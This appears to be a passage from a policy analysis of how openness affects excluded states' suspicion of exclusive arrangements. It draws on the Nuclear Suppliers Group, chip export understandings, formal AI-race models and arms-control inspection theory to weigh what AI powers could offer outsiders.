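Suppose the members now publish a text saying that they mean no harm to anyone. The state thinks a benign group would do this with probability 0.9 and a hostile group with probability 0.8, because a statement like this is easy to make. The odds of hostility were 0.72 to 0.28, or about 2.57. Multiplying them by 0.8/0.9 gives about 2.29, so the text lowers the state's estimated probability of hostility only from 0.72 to 0.70.

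Then the members offer the state admission on conditions it can meet. A hostile group would rarely do this, because the state might accept and get the goods the group wants to deny it. If a hostile group would make the offer with probability 0.1 and a benign one with probability 0.6, the odds that the group is hostile fall to 0.38 and the estimated probability to 0.28.

| What the members do | Probability if hostile | Probability if benign | New estimate |
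|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a reassuring text | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Publish nothing | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.84 |
| Publish the text, then offer a path to admission | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.28 |
| Publish the text, but offer no path | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.84 |

Saying nothing about an arrangement does more harm than publishing a reassuring text does good. This may be why almost every group publishes such a text, and because almost all of them do, the text is weak evidence about any one group.

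Openness can't be expected to make this state less suspicious on average. Before it knows what the members will do, it sees an 83 percent chance that they will publish a text, which would lower its estimate from 0.72 to 0.70, and a 17 percent chance that they will stay silent, which would raise it to 0.84. Weighted by their chances, the two outcomes average 0.72. Disclosure tends to lower suspicion of benign groups and raise suspicion of hostile ones, so members gain from it only if they have something reassuring to show.

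Openness about a hostile aim makes outsiders more alarmed. If a hostile group has a 0.5 probability of openly declaring that it wants the largest possible lead, and a benign group has a 0.1 probability, hearing that declaration would raise an outsider's estimate of the probability that the group is hostile from 0.72 to 0.93. Sullivan's speech probably had a similar effect in Beijing. It was more informative and more alarming than the neutral wording that the Dutch and Japanese governments used.

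Even an offer that includes a real concession may not win over a suspicious government. In the earlier example, the government that began with a 0.60 estimate that the group was hostile had raised it to 0.90 after seeing the rules, and the text and the path to admission together would lower it only to 0.57. The offer also has to be believable. If the state that began at 0.30 thinks a hostile group would make a sham offer with probability 0.5, its estimate falls only from 0.70 to 0.66. A path to admission is just one kind of concession. In the pact that Stafford and Trager modelled, the leader makes another by giving the laggard technical discoveries it could have kept.

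### The nuclear suppliers explain themselves

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) began in secret. In the opening paper of the *2nd NSG International Seminar on the Role of Export Controls* (1999), Alec Baer recalled that seven governments met in London in April 1975 and kept no minutes. France and the Soviet Union had asked for the secrecy. The French government did not want its public to see it moving closer to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it had not joined, and the Soviet government feared losing prestige in poorer countries.

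The New York Times reported on the group two months later. The Dutch were especially unhappy, because they ran a uranium enrichment plant jointly with Germany and Britain and could see that rules made without them would bind them anyway. In 1976 the group responded to the Dutch complaint by admitting the Netherlands rather than by explaining itself. It also admitted Belgium, Italy and Sweden, along with three Soviet allies so that Moscow would not be outnumbered. Baer thought the early secrecy was exaggerated and had damaged the group's image for years.

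The suppliers explained themselves two decades later. In 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty called for more transparency in nuclear export controls, in a passage quoted in a supplier committee's paper, United Nations (2000). The next year the suppliers set up a working group on transparency and wrote an account of their origins, role and activities, which the IAEA circulated to its members as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Australia* (1997). They still update it, and the ninth revision is the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026).

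In October 1997 the Nuclear Suppliers Group held a seminar in Vienna and invited experts from every state. Abdul Minty, the South African official who chaired it, admitted that outsiders had not always understood the suppliers' aims and that the suppliers had not always explained them properly. According to the group's *International Seminar on the Role of Export Controls in Nuclear Non-Proliferation* (1997), its export guidelines were already public, and its members had just released the memorandum behind their controls on dual-use goods. But Minty mentioned no plan to publish individual licensing decisions. The programme listed an Indian nuclear regulator and Iran's ambassador to the IAEA as speakers, though both countries were outside the group. The 1999 seminar in New York went further, with invitations to all United Nations members and support for participants from developing countries.

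Hans Blix, who led the IAEA for sixteen years, told the 1997 seminar that some states still complained of being denied technology, but that there was much wider agreement than before that export controls were necessary. He pointed to the group's steadily growing membership, which Minty put at 34, up from seven founders, and to China's recent decision to tighten its own nuclear export controls.

The seminars can't have caused the change Blix described, because he described it on the first day of the first one. He attributed it to governments' shock at learning how much Iraq had imported for its uranium enrichment programme. In 1999 he added that fewer countries now wanted nuclear power, so the controls obstructed less. Blix was also a guest of the suppliers, so his impression is weak evidence of what their critics thought. The 1999 programme still included a paper on the group's effect on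 "the right to access", so the old complaint evidently persisted.

Statements that Iran, India and other critics made before and after the seminars would be better evidence. India's conduct is a rough guide to its response. India tested nuclear weapons seven months after the Vienna seminar, though nobody could have expected a seminar to prevent that. In 2008 it accepted new obligations when the group offered it civilian nuclear trade in return. That fits the estimate above that a valuable offer has far more effect than a published text, although India's relations with Washington had also changed a good deal by then.

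Even so, the suppliers kept explaining themselves. International Information Programs, a U.S. government information service, records that the group's chair reported contacts with China, Egypt, India and Iran in 2000. China later became a member. NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* notes that members agreed to keep briefing outsiders on the group's aims and activities.

### Two understandings without a text

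The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding on chipmaking equipment in January 2023 but did not publish it. Over the following months, China learned from the allies' national announcements what they would restrict, but not what Washington had asked of them or offered in return.

Publishing the understanding would have supported the allies' claim that they had no particular country in mind if the text covered only equipment with clear military uses, but would have contradicted it if the text named China. Keeping it private gave Beijing only a weak reason to suspect that it did name China, because governments keep diplomatic papers private for many ordinary reasons. A text alone probably would not have changed Beijing's mind in any case. Xi accused Western countries of containment before the Dutch had announced anything, and China protested despite the reasons the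 Dutch published.

The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November 2026 has no known text. Bessent has given differing accounts of it, and a written version would show which is right. Publishing one would also do the two governments little harm, since the pledge takes nothing from third states. But they may have left it unwritten because they could not agree on wording. If so, a demand for publication could have prevented the pledge.

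The Shenzhen pledge is hard to compare with the human-control pledge that Biden and Xi made in 2024, which the White House did put in writing. The two pledges involve the same countries and similar subjects, but they differ in content as well as form, and other governments have had far less time to respond to the Shenzhen pledge.

None of these cases isolates the effect of openness. The suppliers became more open while demand for nuclear technology fell, and the chip allies published their rules when they imposed them. A survey experiment could isolate it. Researchers would describe one arrangement to officials in an excluded state, tell a random half that its text was public, and ask all of them whether they thought it was aimed at their country. Varying the terms separately, for example by adding a path to admission, would show whether openness matters less than the terms themselves. The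 experiment would measure what officials believe but not what their governments would do.

### When knowing a rival's progress adds danger

Openness about capabilities raises a different problem, because accurate information can still be provocative. In *Racing to the Precipice*, an early version of their 2016 model, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) compare races in which competitors know different amounts about each other.

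Each team in the model has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster in which everyone gets 0. If it works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

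The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity e | Maximum capability μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The race is always safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that doesn't know whether it is strong or weak can't tell whether cutting corners would win the race, so it mostly doesn't cut them. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take risks, and a reckless team wins only if all its rivals are weak too. When capabilities are public, a strong leader also takes risks if a rival is close behind. But when enmity is lower and capabilities vary little, making them public can be safer than having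 each team know only its own, as the last row shows. Adding a third team makes every race in the first row more dangerous.

In this model the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax that assumption for two states by letting luck play a part. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where this e is the mathematical constant and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. Suppose two states are level and one reduces its safety by 0.1. Its chance of winning rises from 50 percent to about 52 percent if m is 1, and to about 65 percent if m is 6.

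Public information makes states compete less if they discover they are far apart, but cut corners if they discover they are close. Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness, m, which measures how much a small lead matters. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with high enmity, public information is safer than private information until m reaches 6, so a small lead has to matter a great deal before secrecy is safer. They suggest that decisiveness tends to rise as researchers become surer of how to build a technology, so openness that was harmless early in a race could become dangerous later.

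Two Cold War examples illustrate the model. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were producing missiles like sausages, and the U.S. Air Force privately estimated that Moscow could have hundreds by 1959. The Americans hurried to build their own. In 1961 they had 40 intercontinental missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had four. The Soviet satellite Sputnik was a real demonstration rather than a boast, but it also made the Americans speed up, and they launched their own satellite four months later.

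Emery-Xu and colleagues classify the Soviet missile boast as private information, because no outsider could check it, and Sputnik as public information about a small gap. The classification is reasonable, but they give only one example for each combination of gap size and information type, and they chose the examples to illustrate their model rather than test it. Verified openness would probably have calmed the missile race, because the Soviet Union had only four intercontinental missiles.

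Fudenberg and Koh view openness more favourably. In one version of their model, each company hides its newest system for a fixed time before releasing it. Both companies advance only as fast as safety knowledge does, and each will race forever if it sees that the other has gone faster. The longer new systems stay hidden, the larger the lead a company that cheats can build before its rival responds.

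The more dangerous racing is, the more delay the companies can tolerate. With the values used earlier (g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1), a discount rate of 3, and a disaster rate that is constant whenever capability exceeds safety knowledge, their formulas imply that joint restraint fails at disaster rates below 0.5, however short the delay. At a rate of 0.6, restraint holds only if the delay is at most 0.09 units of the model's time. At 0.9 it holds for delays of up to 0.61 units, and at 1 or more it holds for any delay.

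The models differ because information can be used differently in each. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once, so knowing a rival's capability can only help them decide how hard to compete. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies keep watching each other and can respond if one breaks a promise. Leading states that had agreed to slow down would therefore have good reason to show each other their unreleased models. They wouldn't necessarily have reason to show them to a third state. A state far behind would probably be discouraged by what it saw, but one close behind might discover that it could take the lead by testing a little less.

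### Inspections that reveal too much

Members could also let others check their conduct. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is hard because an inspector who can confirm that a state is keeping an agreement usually learns other things too. Inspectors who visit a military base to confirm that it holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

Their model has one state that might secretly arm and another that monitors it. If discounting of the future is left out, monitoring deters cheating when

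[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, τ the chance that the monitor detects it, S the most the monitor can offer for compliance, G the gain from arming successfully, and k the cost of arming. If λ is 0.1, S is 4, G is 20 and k is 0.5, then τ must be at least 0.31. If G rises to 30, τ must be at least 0.58.

With greater access, τ rises, but the monitor also learns more about how to win a conflict. Beyond some point, the monitor would rather use that knowledge than keep the agreement. If that point is at τ = 0.5, a deal is possible in the first case but not in the second.

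Iraq is their clearest example. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies knew that Iraq was good at concealment, so finding no evidence didn't reassure them. Iraq's secrecy protected the regime from spies but contributed to the war that destroyed it. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that could have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful limits in that period covered large warships, which rivals could count by ordinary espionage.

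Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off between transparency and security to be worst for things that are small, quick to build and similar to civilian goods, and for sites that hold other secrets. AI fits most of that description. An inspector who could establish what model a company was training might also learn the company's training methods or see a way to steal the model. Inspectors who only counted chips would learn fewer secrets, but they would also have less proof of compliance. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control* describes a seminar in which Vaynman applied the argument to new technologies.

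The model includes only two states, but it may explain why leading states would seldom let outsiders watch their inspections. Each additional observer could learn their secrets without making either state surer that the other was complying. The two might instead tell outsiders only the result. Outsiders would have some reason to believe it if the two were serious rivals, because each would gain by exposing the other's cheating. They would have less reason to believe it if they suspected the two of colluding.

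### What AI powers could offer outsiders

Regular briefings would be the easiest step, though some Chinese experts want to go further and extend parts of the US-China talks to other states. A group with hostile aims could also give briefings, so they would probably have the same effect as the reassuring text. They could still correct particular mistakes. For example, Jervis expected outsiders to overestimate how united an alliance is, and members might weaken that impression if they briefed separately and admitted their disagreements. In 2023 the European Leadership Network urged the Nuclear Suppliers Group to do more to reach countries outside it, partly because admitting more of them would make consensus harder. Members therefore have good reason to prefer briefings to admission, which also makes it reasonable for outsiders to be dissatisfied with briefings.

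Washington and Beijing could publish their definition of an AI incident, preferably as a draft for others to comment on. This would address the fear that the two will settle the definition alone and impose it, and it would expose few technical secrets. However, a careless developer might learn from a very exact threshold what it could get away with not reporting. The definition would be more convincing if it came with a duty to warn any country whose computers an AI agent had entered, as Australia would have wanted, because the two governments would sometimes have to admit failures by their own companies. Publishing reports on individual incidents is riskier. Coe and Vaynman cite work by Carnegie and Carson on a similar problem, in which a government that reveals evidence of cheating may lose its ability to detect the next case.

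Published conditions for entry would do the most to lower suspicion, if the excluded state could meet them. India and Pakistan have applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that the group refused them because they are outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They could join that treaty only by giving up their nuclear weapons, so the condition, though clear and public, gives them almost no way in. An AI group could instead set conditions that a government can meet within a few years, such as prosecuting chip smugglers or testing models before release.

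Offering excluded states a way to earn access would suit a supply-chain coalition or the network of testing institutes better than the chip controls. The United States wants to keep a lead over China, so it can't offer China a way to earn unrestricted chips without giving up that aim. It could publish more exact conditions under which a particular Chinese company or data centre would get a licence, and then follow them. Chinese officials could check whether the licences Washington granted matched those conditions.

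Reports to the United Nations would give every government the same information, but two powers with something to hide could easily write reports that reveal little. How useful the reports were would depend on whether other states could question the two powers or send someone to check. Blix raised a bolder possibility at the 1999 seminar when he asked why the suppliers did not move all their procedures into the IAEA, though in 1997 he had doubted that the agency's members could reach a consensus on export controls. Moving the US-China talks into the United Nations would face the same difficulty, because Washington opposes global regulation of AI and many governments care more about access than about accidents.
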